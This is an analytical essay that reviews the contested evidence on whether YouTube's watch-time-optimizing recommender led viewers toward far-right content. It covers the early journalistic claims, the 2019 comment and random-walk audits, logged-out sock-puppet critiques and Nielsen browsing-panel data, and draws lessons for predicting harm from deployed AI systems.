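# What the contested evidence on YouTube radicalization teaches about predicting harm from AI

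## The "rabbit hole" claim and how YouTube chooses videos

YouTube's recommender is the software that picks and ranks the videos each viewer sees on the homepage, in the sidebar beside a playing video, and in the autoplay queue. In 2018 and 2019, journalists and scholars warned that it was leading ordinary viewers from mainstream videos to conspiracy theories and white nationalism, a process popularly called the "rabbit hole". YouTube denied this. Researchers have since tested the claim in several ways, and their results seem to conflict.

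The recommender is also an early and very large example of a deployed optimizer, an AI system in public use that its developers tune to raise a measured quantity such as watch time. Critics predicted a particular social harm from it when almost nobody outside the company had good data. People now give similar warnings about newer AI systems under similar conditions, which is a reason to examine what YouTube's critics predicted and on what grounds.

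The harm in the "rabbit hole" claim is radicalization, a change in beliefs, feelings or behavior toward justifying conflict or violence between groups. Most later studies measure viewing as a stand-in for radicalization.

### What the critics claimed

Some of the earliest evidence came from Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2011 and whom Google fired in 2013. Google cited his job performance; he says he had pushed too hard for changes to the recommender. According to MIT Technology Review (2018), Chaslot wrote a program that opened a video, clicked on the "Up next" suggestion, and kept repeating that step. Weeks after the 2016 US presidential election, he reported that more than 80% of the recommended videos favored Donald Trump, whether the program had begun with a search for "Trump" or for "Clinton" (quoted in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's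 Ideological "Rabbit Hole"*, 2022). He later reported that searches such as "vaccines facts" led toward conspiracy videos. The 80% figure measures political slant, and a pro-Trump video need not be more extreme than the one before it, so the figure is only weak evidence about escalation, in which a sequence of recommendations moves a viewer to more extreme content.

Zeynep Tufekci, a scholar of technology and society, made the claim famous in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), a New York Times opinion piece centered on escalation. She had already raised the worry in a radio interview, WAMC's *How YouTube Is Changing Our Viewing Habits* (2017). In the essay, she described watching Trump rallies for an article and then finding white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial among her recommendations. She opened a second account, watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and soon received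 left-leaning conspiracy videos. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. She concluded that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

Tufekci pointed out that Google sells advertising and can show more of it when people stay longer. She argued that its software had apparently found that people stay for material more extreme than what they started with. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugar and fat as its customers' tastes adjust, which implies that the recommender changes preferences as well as catering to them. She acknowledged that good data was hard to come by, but cited Chaslot's work and a Wall Street Journal investigation as first signs that her suspicion was correct. Her own test involved two accounts, and she gave no counts.

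*The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), by New York Times reporter Kevin Roose, tells the story of Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout looking for help with his life. In late 2014 YouTube recommended him a self-improvement video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host with far-right views. Over the next two years Cain began watching more and more right-wing creators, and in 2016 he watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than twice as many as in 2015. He says he never accepted Holocaust denial or the idea of a white ethnostate. In 2018 videos by left-wing creators began to appear in his recommendations, including debates with people he followed, and they eventually drew him out of the movement.

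Cain gave Roose a viewing history of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. The history begins in 2015, after the recommendation that Cain remembers as the start, and it cannot show what he would have watched on a site with a different recommender. Roose wrote only that YouTube "may have played a role", and he named loneliness and persuasive creators as factors alongside the software. YouTube officials told him that in their internal tests, people who watched one extreme video then received, on average, more moderate recommendations, but they declined to share the data.

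Rebecca Lewis had already given a different account in *Alternative Influence* (2018), a report for the research institute Data & Society. She mapped about 65 political influencers across 81 channels, from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists. She recorded which of them appeared as guests in one another's videos between January 2017 and April 2018, and found a dense network in which a viewer could move from moderate to extreme figures in a few steps. In one case, Dave Rubin interviewed Molyneux and left his claims about race and intelligence largely unchallenged. A commenter who had never heard of Molyneux found him reasonable and planned to subscribe.

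Influence also ran from audience to creator. Lewis describes a YouTuber, Blaire White, who mildly criticized feminism in her early videos. Her viewers asked her to work with a more hardline anti-feminist, and White's next video called feminism a cancer. Lewis still assigned YouTube some responsibility, since it paid these creators a share of its advertising revenue. She agreed that Tufekci and Chaslot had found a real problem, but objected that they treated it as a technical matter when it was also a social one. She held that the path to radicalization would remain even if YouTube removed its recommender. If Tufekci is right, changing the recommender should sharply reduce extremist viewing, whereas if Lewis is right, much of the audience will still arrive through subscriptions, searches and links. Lewis's map establishes that the path exists but not how many people follow it, and she wrote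 that it would take more research to learn how far guest appearances radicalize viewers.

### How the recommender works

Google engineers described the basic design of YouTube's recommendation system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016). The system works in two stages. The first, candidate generation, narrows millions of videos to a few hundred that might suit a given viewer. Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations drive 70% of what we watch* lists the main inputs: what the viewer has recently watched and searched for, how long each viewing lasted, likes and dislikes, the viewer's age, gender and location, and the age of the video.

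Much of this selection depends on similarities between viewers. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, explains that if people who share a viewer's taste in tennis videos also enjoy jazz, the system may recommend jazz to that viewer, who has never played any. The system can link videos on unrelated subjects if the same people watch them. The guest appearances Lewis recorded could therefore affect recommendations, because an interview that sends one creator's fans to another's channel creates the kind of shared audience that candidate generation uses. So her social explanation and Tufekci's technical one are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

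The second stage ranks the few hundred candidates. The 2016 paper, quoted in Tubefilter (2017), gives the ranking objective as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression", where an impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to one viewer. The engineers estimated expected watch time with weighted logistic regression, which *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (acolyer, 2016) explains. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click. In the weighted form, an impression without a click counts once, and an impression with a click counts in proportion to how long the viewer then watched. With N impressions, k clicks and watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the model learns odds of (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k). Clicks are rare, so N − k is close to N, and these odds are close to the average watch time per impression.

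The choice of objective can change which video ranks first. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. One has a lurid thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after 20 seconds. The other is a long interview that gets 20 clicks, and viewers watch for 300 seconds. The lurid video ranks first by clicks, with five times as many, but the interview ranks first by watch time, with an average of 6 seconds per impression against 2.

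Until March 15, 2012, YouTube's recommender aimed at views, and creators had learned to get them with misleading titles and pictures. To address this problem, YouTube made watch time the deciding measure. Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that daily views immediately fell by about 20%, while total viewing time rose. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) told creators that the site now favored videos that increased viewing time across YouTube. It counted "successive views thereafter" as well as the next one, so a video could get credit for the viewing that followed it. The change had nothing to do with politics, and Roose notes that the software treated a white nationalist monologue no differently from a cake-icing tutorial. In his view, far-right creators gained because they already made long, provocative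 videos.

YouTube kept changing the system. Former and current employees told Roose that the neural networks introduced from 2015 tended to confine people to niches until they grew bored, and that Google's researchers then added a method called Reinforce. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices work best over a longer period. Its purpose was to find recommendations that would widen viewers' tastes so that they would watch more over time. A Google researcher said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but said the aim was to make recommendations more accurate and less biased toward popular videos. The company also asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, predicts the ratings of those who do not respond, and counts viewing time as "valued" only when the rating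 is four or five.

None of these objectives mentions extremity, so whether the software favors extreme videos depends on whose attention they hold. Goodrow writes that YouTube has seen no evidence that videos close to breaking its rules are more engaging on average, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. This weakens the idea that extreme videos generally increase watch time. It is a weaker reply to the case of Cain, because a personalized system ranks videos for each viewer separately, and Goodrow also says that a very small portion of viewers do find such content satisfying. Those viewers form the tail, the small group at the extreme of a distribution, and a healthy average doesn't rule out problems among them.

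Nearly every account of the controversy repeats that recommendations drive 70% of viewing. The number comes from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who gave it during a panel at the CES trade show in January 2018. CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) reported it as more than 70% of time spent on the site, after correcting an earlier version. CBS News' *CES* (2018) still gives the uncorrected "more than 75 percent". The figure covers all viewing, including music and cooking videos, and CNET's report doesn't break it down by homepage, sidebar and autoplay. It describes how people arrived at videos, so it doesn't mean that 70% of viewing would vanish without the recommender. Many people would have found the same videos by searching.

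### Five links

The rabbit hole claim joins several statements that researchers can test separately:

1. The recommender offers extreme videos to people who have not sought them out.
2. Its recommendations escalate, so that each step tends to be more extreme than the last.
3. People follow those recommendations.
4. As a result they watch more extreme material than they otherwise would.
5. That viewing changes their beliefs or conduct.

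Chaslot's program could provide evidence of which videos the recommender offers and in what order, but not of whether people follow the recommendations, because the program clicked whatever came next. Cain's testimony is evidence that one man's beliefs changed, but the cause is uncertain. In Lewis's account, viewers can come to watch extreme videos and change their beliefs without the recommender offering increasingly extreme videos, if they follow a guest from one channel to another on their own.

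Escalation is also different from narrowing, in which the recommender offers more and more of the same kind of content, but the content doesn't become more extreme. YouTube has admitted to narrowing. Its *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* (2019) describes complaints from people who watched one snickerdoodle recipe and then saw endless cookie videos. Narrowing is a serious problem when a person who already watches white nationalist videos is offered only more of them, but the recommender did not lead that person to those videos in the first place.

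### The vocabulary of the tests

Outsiders can see how many views a video has but not how often YouTube recommended it. As Chaslot pointed out to MIT Technology Review, 2.5 million views might come from 50 million recommendations, or from 500,000 recommendations and a lot of sharing between friends. Researchers have therefore relied on audits. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), following earlier work, defines an audit as querying an algorithm repeatedly and systematically, recording the results, and inferring its hidden workings from them. For example, someone could carry out a small audit by searching for "flu vaccine" from a fresh browser every morning for a month and writing down the first ten suggestions.

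A sock puppet is an automated account or browser that imitates a user in such a test. Researchers "train" it by having it watch videos first. One puppet might watch fifty hunting videos and another fifty knitting videos before both open the same news clip. Any systematic difference between their sidebar recommendations then comes from their watch histories. An untrained puppet has no watch history. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told The Markup that such bots show the recommender's default settings, which is not how people encounter it in daily life.

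The counterfactual is what the same person would have watched or believed under a different algorithm, or under none. Suppose a man watched three hours of far-right videos last month, all from the sidebar. The recommender added three hours if he would otherwise have watched football, but nothing if he would have searched for the same videos anyway. Nobody can observe what he would have done, so every study has to estimate it or do without it. The comparison also needs a specific alternative. Brown notes that chronological feeds and keyword rankings are algorithms too, with harms of their own, and that people who debate engagement-based ranking often don't say what they are comparing it with.

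An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to measure, including for whom, when and compared with what. "Does YouTube radicalize people?" is too vague to be one. One estimand would be the share of sidebar suggestions that point to white nationalist channels when a new US account opens a Fox News video in March 2019. Another would be the extra minutes of videos from those channels that the average American adult watched in 2020 because of personalized recommendations, compared with a feed of subscriptions only. The first could be large even if the second is close to zero.

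### What YouTube changed in January 2019

In *Up Next*, written for Fortune, Kelleher (2019) reported that YouTube had promised on January 25, 2019, to recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking the site's rules. The promise came a day after BuzzFeed published a feature on the videos that the "Up next" queue led to. It also covered videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, and YouTube's examples were miracle cures, a flat Earth and false claims about the attacks of September 11, 2001. Human evaluators rate sample videos, and models trained on their ratings find the rest. YouTube said that the change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site and would start in the United States. The videos stayed online, and they could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

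The company has published two main figures for the effect. Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reports that US views of such content from recommendations fell by over 50%. This figure counts views, though people sometimes cite it as watch time. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019) reports an average drop of 70% in US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation "coming from non-subscribed recommendations", meaning recommendations of channels the viewer does not subscribe to. This second figure, which is unrelated to Mohan's 70%, compares the 28 days from September 17 to October 14, 2019, with January and reflects more than 30 separate changes.

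Neither number measures how much borderline content people watched in total, but the Washington Post's *What's happened to those conspiracy theory videos on YouTube?* described the second as a 70% cut in the average time US viewers spent on it. If a viewer watched ten hours of such videos a month, two from recommendations of channels they didn't subscribe to and eight from subscriptions and searches, a 70% cut in the first source would remove 1.4 hours, or 14% of the total. The reduction would be smaller if the viewer searched for the missing videos. The proportions in January 2019 are unknown because YouTube published percentages but not hours. By 2021, according to Goodrow, recommendations of channels viewers didn't subscribe to accounted for less than half of borderline content views.

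The figures support part of the critics' case. Recommendations had been leading non-subscribers to enough of this material that YouTube wanted to reduce it, and YouTube could do so by changing the ranking. The figures don't measure escalation or belief. They also cover mainly misinformation, whereas Tufekci, Roose and Lewis worried most about political extremism, which YouTube handled partly through other rules. In 2017 it limited recommendations and other features for supremacist videos, which Google says cut their views by 80% on average. In June 2019 it banned videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination. A friendly interview with a guest who holds such views, like those Lewis documented, may fall under neither policy.

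Because of these changes, the result of testing the rabbit hole claim can depend on when the data was collected. An audit run in late 2019 examined a recommender that YouTube had already altered, so finding no rabbit hole then can't tell us what appeared in Cain's sidebar in 2015.

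## The first two audits: comment histories and simulated clicks

Two studies from 2019 were the first to test the rabbit hole claim with large datasets, and they seemed to reach opposite conclusions. One tracked people who commented on political videos and reported strong evidence of radicalization. The other mapped the recommendations that YouTube gave to anonymous visitors and reported that they led away from extremism. Both could be correct, because the first mainly measured what people did over more than a decade, while the second measured what the recommender offered anonymous visitors in 2019.

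### Following the commenters

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels, along with more than 72 million comments from almost 6 million accounts. They sorted the channels into four groups:

- 84 Alt-right channels, which promote ideas such as a white ethnostate.
- 112 Alt-lite channels, whose creators deny being white supremacists but often flirt with related ideas, such as the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory.
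- 85 channels of the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose circle of academics and podcasters that includes Joe Rogan and Jordan Peterson. They discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily taking extreme positions.
- 68 channels of media outlets such as Vox and the Guardian, for comparison.

The team began with channels named in existing reports, including Lewis's, and found more through searches and links between channels. Two authors then watched at least five minutes of each new channel. They agreed on about 76% of the labels and settled the rest by discussion. They reserved the Alt-right label for the most extreme creators and labeled Stefan Molyneux Alt-lite, so Caleb Cain's discovery of Molyneux would not have counted as exposure to extreme content. Each label also covers a channel's whole history, even though one Alt-right channel, The Golden One, began with videos about workouts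 and video games.

Viewing histories are private but comments are public, so the researchers used comments as a sign of who watched what. They took everyone who had commented only on the milder channels (Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web) in a given period, and checked whether the same accounts commented on Alt-right videos in later years. They did the same for people who had commented only on media channels. These are the results for the people they began tracking in 2017:

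| Commented in 2017 only on | People | Commented again in 2018 | Of these, on an Alt-right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web | 1,251,674 | 619,501 | 74,534 (12.0%) |
| Alt-lite | 777,106 | 352,938 | 44,017 (12.5%) |
| Intellectual Dark Web | 420,116 | 206,053 | 14,268 (6.9%) |
| Media | 696,297 | 214,600 | 7,809 (3.6%) |

The 12% in the first row is a share of the people who commented again in 2018 on any channel in the study. About half of the original 1.25 million did not, so the figure is 6% of the whole group. Most of the movement was also slight, since about two-thirds of those who reached the Alt-right commented on only one or two of its videos.

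The researchers also worked backward from the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018. Roughly 40% of them had once commented only on the milder channels, and at most 6% had once commented only on media channels. Part of this gap comes from group size, since among the people tracked from 2017, the milder channels had almost three times as many returning commenters as the media channels. The milder channels' returning commenters were also a little over three times as likely to go on to comment on Alt-right videos.

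### Following the recommendations

To study the recommender, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations between May and July 2019, without logging in. The video recommendations came from the sidebar, and the channel recommendations came from a list of related channels on each channel's page.

They turned each set into a network of channels, with links weighted by how often YouTube recommended one channel from another. A simulated visitor started at a channel in a chosen group, with popular channels more likely to be picked, and took a random walk of five steps. If 3% of a channel's recommendations pointed to a particular channel, the visitor had a 3% chance of going there next. The researchers ran 10,000 walks for each starting group.

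When the walks followed channel recommendations, about 4% of those that started in the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right channel within five steps, as did 1.5% of those that started in the Intellectual Dark Web. About a quarter of the walks from the Intellectual Dark Web reached an Alt-lite channel. When the walks followed video recommendations instead, the chance of getting from the Alt-lite to the Alt-right fell to about 0.05%.

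The researchers gave more weight to the channel walks. In the video network, more than 75% of recommendations pointed to channels outside the study, and the researchers had to bar the simulated visitor from following them. Because a real visitor would usually have left for those other channels, 0.05% is probably too high an estimate of where random clicking leads. But people mostly find videos through video recommendations, and Horta Ribeiro (2019) accepted in a blog post, *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, that related channels do not play a big role on YouTube, so the smaller number is closer to ordinary use.

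The researchers pointed out that a small percentage can still matter on a site of this size. About 0.13% of the video recommendations from Alt-lite channels pointed to the Alt-right, and the Alt-lite videos published in 2018 had about 1.1 billion views. If each view came with ten suggestions, that would mean about 14 million suggestions of Alt-right videos, though nobody knows how many people would have clicked on them. Real viewers also choose what to click, and someone drawn to extreme titles would find such videos more often than a random walker. Horta Ribeiro later studied this difference between simulated and real users in work on what he calls the "amplification paradox".

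Horta Ribeiro and colleagues called the migration strong evidence that users were radicalizing, but they wrote that their data did not allow "bold claims" about whether recommendations steer people toward extreme content. They had seen a tiny fraction of recommendations, and none of them were personalized. They also wrote that their work gave little insight into why the migration happened. The comments they studied run through 2018, while the recommendations come from the months after YouTube's January 2019 change. In his blog post, Horta Ribeiro complained that others had consistently presented the paper as a study of the algorithm.

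### Mapping what anonymous visitors see

In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), Mark Ledwich, a software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, studied the recommender directly. They covered 816 channels that devoted more than 30% of their content to politics or culture, nearly all with over 10,000 subscribers. They and a volunteer watched an average of more than 60 hours of video each and labeled the channels from a list of 18 labels, such as "Libertarian", "Conspiracy" and "Anti-SJW" (critics of "social justice warriors"). A channel received a label when at least two of the three agreed on it. Ledwich and Zaitsev then merged the labels into broader groups.

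A program recorded the recommendations beside these channels' videos every day, without logging in. From these records and the videos' view counts, Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated the number of impressions:

impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The 10 stands for the top ten suggestions beside each video. If video A has 1,000 views and one-fifth of its recorded recommendations point to video B, the formula gives 2,000 impressions.

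By this measure, recommendations from almost every group went mostly toward large mainstream channels. Of the recommendations from center and left mainstream media, 51% stayed within the group, 18.2% went to the "Partisan Left" and 11% went to the "Partisan Right". Fox News received over half of the recommendations that went to the Partisan Right. Almost no recommendations went to conspiracy channels or to the 37 "White Identitarian" channels, whose creators promote white superiority. Independent creators on the left, including socialists, were also disadvantaged, so the main divide was between big media companies and individuals.

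Ledwich and Zaitsev used these results to judge four claims. They found partial support for "radical bubbles", in which viewers of radical videos mostly receive more of the same. They rejected the claims that the recommender prefers right-wing content, that it exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out, and that it leads viewers from mainstream channels to the far right. They concluded that the recommender "actively discourages" visits to extremist content.

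That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because a record of recommendations doesn't show what people would otherwise seek out. The study's emphasis on net flows can also hide new exposure. Suppose extremist channels send 100,000 impressions a day to mainstream channels and receive 20,000 in return. On balance, the recommender is drawing attention away from extremist channels, but it is still suggesting their videos 20,000 times a day, perhaps sometimes to people who have never seen one.

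The two audits also label channels differently. Ledwich and Zaitsev give Molyneux as an example of a White Identitarian, their most extreme racial category, whereas Horta Ribeiro's team put him in the Alt-lite. He had 193 million views, about three times as many as the largest channel that team labeled Alt-right. Moving him alone between the Alt-lite and the Alt-right would noticeably change how large the extreme audience appears and how often people appear to reach extreme content.

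### The dispute over logged-out data

Critics quickly attacked the decision not to log in. According to Tubefilter, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that the study had no real users or model of how they behave, and that "whatever they measured, it's not radicalization". Kevin Roose replied that researchers have to study radicalization with personalized data gathered over time, because that is how people experience it on YouTube. Tufekci laughed at the idea of studying recommendation algorithms without logging in, according to Quartz.

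Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated the objection. They argued that YouTube was unlikely to use vastly different criteria for anonymous and logged-in viewers, and cited a description of the system by Google engineers. But that description counts against their argument because it explicitly lists a viewer's watch history among the inputs, as Sancho McCann pointed out in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*. Ledwich and Zaitsev themselves noted that recommendations became more specific with each video watched. McCann still considered the study valuable. He rewrote its abstract so that every finding applied only to new viewers with no history, and these narrower conclusions fit the data well.

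Ledwich and Zaitsev gave different descriptions of their result. Ledwich wrote on Twitter that the algorithm "has a deradicalizing influence". Zaitsev told a reporter that the two of them had not really claimed this, only that it was a leap to say that the algorithm radicalizes people, though Tubefilter notes that she later denied distancing herself from him.

Some of the criticism went too far. Tubefilter wrote that the algorithm is "literally incapable" of leading a logged-out user to increasingly radical content. But recommendations also depend on the video that is playing, so a chain of them can escalate without any watch history, as Chaslot's program was meant to show. Another team, writing for Brookings, studied non-personalized channel recommendations and concluded that such systems can still learn to promote extremist content. The objection about logging in applies equally to the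 random walks of Horta Ribeiro's team, which are no better as evidence about people with long viewing histories.

Ledwich and Zaitsev later tested their assumption with Anton Laukemper in *Radical Bubbles on YouTube?* (2022), using bots with watch histories. Most of the bots received a moderately narrowed set of recommendations, though the effect was weak for those that watched conspiracy channels. But nearly all the political bots received fewer mainstream recommendations than an anonymous viewer did, so the 2019 results had overstated how strongly the recommender pushes politically engaged viewers toward mainstream media.

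### From migration to cause

The strongest finding in either audit is the movement of commenters toward the Alt-right. To conclude from this that YouTube's algorithm radicalized them, one has to assume that the comments reflect agreement, that the movement reflects a change in people's views, and that recommendations caused the change.

Ledwich and Zaitsev questioned the first assumption, since people sometimes comment to provoke. Horta Ribeiro's team had checked 900 randomly chosen comments, 300 from each of the three communities, and found only five that criticized the video. This is good evidence that most comments are friendly, but weaker evidence about newcomers. Frequent commenters dominate a random sample of comments, so someone who commented only once, to argue, would rarely appear in it.

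Ledwich and Zaitsev also objected that few viewers comment. Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views and only about ten thousand comments. Horta Ribeiro's team answered that Alt-right viewers comment unusually often, with nearly one comment for every five views by 2018. But their own yearly totals, 2.7 million comments and 106 million views, give about one comment for every 39 views. That is still more than five times the rate on the media channels, but studying comments still misses most viewers.

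Growth in commenting could also produce much of the migration without anyone being drawn to extremes. Between 2017 and 2018, yearly comments more than doubled on Alt-right and Intellectual Dark Web channels and rose more than fourfold on the media channels. In 2018, about 8% of all comments on the three political communities were on Alt-right videos. If people had scattered their comments across those communities at random, anyone who left two would have had a 15% chance of commenting on an Alt-right video at least once. A migration rate of 12% therefore doesn't prove that people were especially drawn to the extreme. The much lower rate among media commenters shows, though, that the milder channels and the Alt-right attract similar people.

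People also moved in the other direction. Of those who commented only on Alt-right videos in 2017 and commented again in 2018, 45% commented on an Alt-lite video, 30% on one from the Intellectual Dark Web and 54% on one from a media channel. These rates are higher than the 12% partly because the other groups are far larger and easier to come across. In absolute numbers, more people moved toward the Alt-right, with about 75,000 reaching it from the milder channels and at most 22,500 going from it to them. The Alt-right was gaining commenters, but many of its existing commenters were also active elsewhere, which doesn't fit the image of a one-way pipeline.

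In *Right-Wing YouTube* (2022), first circulated as a working paper in 2019, Munger and Phillips offered a different explanation for the trail. They argued that an audience for far-right videos already existed but had nothing to watch. YouTube made such videos cheap to produce, since one person with a webcam could fill hours, and creators could earn money from donations as well as advertising. Many potential viewers were isolated, distrusted mainstream institutions and had time to spare. When more extreme videos appeared, these people switched to them without changing their minds.

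Growth in the number of Alt-right videos could look like radicalization in the data from Horta Ribeiro's team. The Alt-right channels published 958 videos in 2015 and 5,843 in 2018. A man who already held white nationalist views in 2015 might have commented only on Alt-lite videos because there were few Alt-right ones. If he found an Alt-right channel in 2018, the analysis would count him as a migrant, although his beliefs had stayed the same.

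Munger and Phillips examined 35 right-wing channels from Lewis's list. Views of Alt-right and Alt-lite videos rose from 2013 to 2016, then fell steeply from mid-2017, even as those creators uploaded more. Views of more conventional conservatives, such as Ben Shapiro, kept growing or leveled off. Munger and Phillips inferred that many viewers had watched the far right only because it came closest to their own views, and left once conservatives offered something closer. If watching extreme videos reliably made people want more, the audience should have grown as creators uploaded more.

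Munger and Phillips argued that the algorithm probably did not cause the decline, because the decline began well before January 2019. But YouTube had already limited recommendations for supremacist videos in 2017, the year it began, so the timing fits an algorithmic explanation at least as well for the most extreme videos. They acknowledged that earlier changes to the recommender might have hurt the far right, and that the recommender might still play a large role.

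Horta Ribeiro replied to the working paper in October 2019. He agreed that it was too simple to think of the algorithm as infecting viewers with what Munger and Phillips had called a "zombie bite". He suspected that the fall in views partly reflected bans, since YouTube had removed the first, third and fifth most viewed Alt-right channels in his data. His main objection was that supply and demand could not explain the migration. He thought the Alt-right had drawn in new people, not just served white supremacists who had been waiting for it. The data on people tracked from 2017 offer some support for this. Alt-right channels published more than 3,500 videos that year, so a lack of supply can hardly explain why these people commented only on milder channels. But they may not have found the Alt-right channels yet, and the study did not measure what they believed before or after.

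Horta Ribeiro also accepted that his team had not shown a noteworthy effect of the algorithm on the Alt-right's audience, but he insisted that this was not evidence of no effect. He listed three possible causes: radicalization that long predates recommenders, YouTube's suitability for niche content, and the algorithm itself. He wrote that he did not know how much each contributed. Comments cannot show this, because they don't record whether a person reached the video from the sidebar, a search, a subscription or a link on another site.

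## Records of what real viewers watched, 2016 to 2020

Comment data covers only viewers who post comments, and simulated clicks show only what YouTube recommends to a visitor without a history. Two later studies used records of the pages that Americans opened in their own browsers. One covers more than 300,000 people over four years but lacks the recommendations YouTube gave them. The other covers about 1,200 people for part of 2020 and includes the recommendations. In both studies, far-right videos had a small, devoted audience, which often reached them without clicking recommendations in the sidebar.

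### Four years of browsing records

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used a nationally representative panel run by Nielsen, an audience measurement company. Nielsen records the web addresses panel members open on desktop computers. Between January 2016 and December 2019, 309,813 members visited YouTube and opened videos about 21.4 million times.

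The researchers identified political videos by combining the channel lists of Horta Ribeiro's team and of Ledwich and Zaitsev. They sorted 974 channels into six categories: far left, left, center, right, far right and "anti-woke". Alt-right channels went into the far-right category. The anti-woke category consists mostly of Intellectual Dark Web and Anti-SJW channels, whose creators oppose progressive movements on race and identity but often call themselves free thinkers or liberals.

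About a fifth of the videos in the records were no longer available. Some were missing because YouTube had closed their channels, including that of the conspiracy outlet InfoWars, so leaving them out could have removed some of the most extreme material. The researchers found the channels of 69,611 missing videos in datasets that other teams had collected while the videos were still online. They used these videos to train software to guess the categories of the rest from 96 clues, such as the political slant of the news sites a viewer visited just before and after, and the other videos watched in the same sitting. Given a random far-right video and a random video from another category, the software would rate the far-right one as more likely to be far right 97% of the time. The researchers accepted only confident guesses, so their totals are low estimates, and they repeated some of the analysis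 with a looser threshold.

The software can recognize a deleted white nationalist video more easily if its viewers opened it between two Breitbart articles than if they opened it between two cooking videos. It is therefore most likely to miss accidental viewers, who are the people critics worried about when they made the rabbit hole claim. It may also exaggerate how closely people's YouTube viewing matches their reading elsewhere.

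The researchers next grouped the viewers. For each month, they calculated how everyone who had spent at least a minute on the political channels divided their political viewing time among the six categories. Someone who watched 45 minutes of far-right videos and five minutes of centrist ones would score 90% far-right and 10% centrist. A clustering program sorted people with similar scores into six groups, each dominated by one category. More than 70% of the people spent at least 80% of their political viewing time on a single category.

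On average, the far-right group made up about 0.05% of users. It was largest at the end of 2016 and then shrank slightly. But many more users may have seen a far-right video at some point, because a person who watched an hour of CNN and ten minutes of a white nationalist's videos in the same month would be counted in a mainstream group. A person whose only political viewing was two minutes of a far-right video would be counted in the far-right group.

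The time people spent on these videos grew faster than the audience. Far-right videos took up 0.17% of all watch time in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019. Anti-woke videos rose from 0.31% to 1.02%, and by the end people spent more time on them than on any other political category except the left. News as a whole grew only from 8% to 11%. The median time viewers spent on a far-right video also rose, from two minutes to three. Munger and Phillips had found that views of Alt-right and Alt-lite videos fell steeply from mid-2017, but they counted total views of a few channels. The figures here are shares of Americans' viewing time on desktop computers, which can rise even as an audience shrinks if each person watches more.

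Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tracked movement between the groups and found that most people stayed in the same group from one month to the next. About 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group in the following month, compared with 4% of the right and 1% of the center. In the other direction, 6% of the far-right group moved to the anti-woke group. The researchers found no clear evidence that anti-woke channels are a gateway to the far right. Still, if each member of the anti-woke group had an independent 2% chance of moving to the far-right group each month, about one in five would do so within a year. The true share would be lower if the same few people kept moving back and forth.

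Another analysis measured how viewing changed after people watched a burst of at least four videos of one category in a single sitting, compared with similar people who had never watched more than one such video at a time. After a person's first burst of far-right videos, daily far-right viewing rose by 31 seconds more than in the comparison group, with a margin of error of about 20 seconds. The increase after a burst of anti-woke videos was almost twice as large as for other categories. The researchers warn that the bursts may not have caused the increase, since people who watch four such videos in a row may already be growing more interested in them.

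### Three indirect tests of the recommender

Nielsen's records list the videos that people opened but not the suggestions beside them. The researchers could not tell whether someone had clicked on a recommendation, so they looked for indirect signs.

They began with the page that each person had opened immediately before a video:

| Page opened just before | Far-right videos | Anti-woke videos | Left videos | Center videos |
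|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Search, on YouTube or elsewhere | 6.4% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| A YouTube channel or user page | 6.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| A page outside YouTube | 41.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 40.2% |
| Another YouTube page | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that only 36% of far-right views came directly after another video, whereas nearly 55% came from outside links, searches or the homepage. But the homepage consists largely of recommendations. If it counts as part of the recommender, the recommender could be responsible for up to 44% of far-right views, compared with up to 51% each for left and anti-woke videos. So the table is fairly good evidence that far-right videos did not depend on the recommender more than other political videos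 did, but the recommender may still have delivered many of them.

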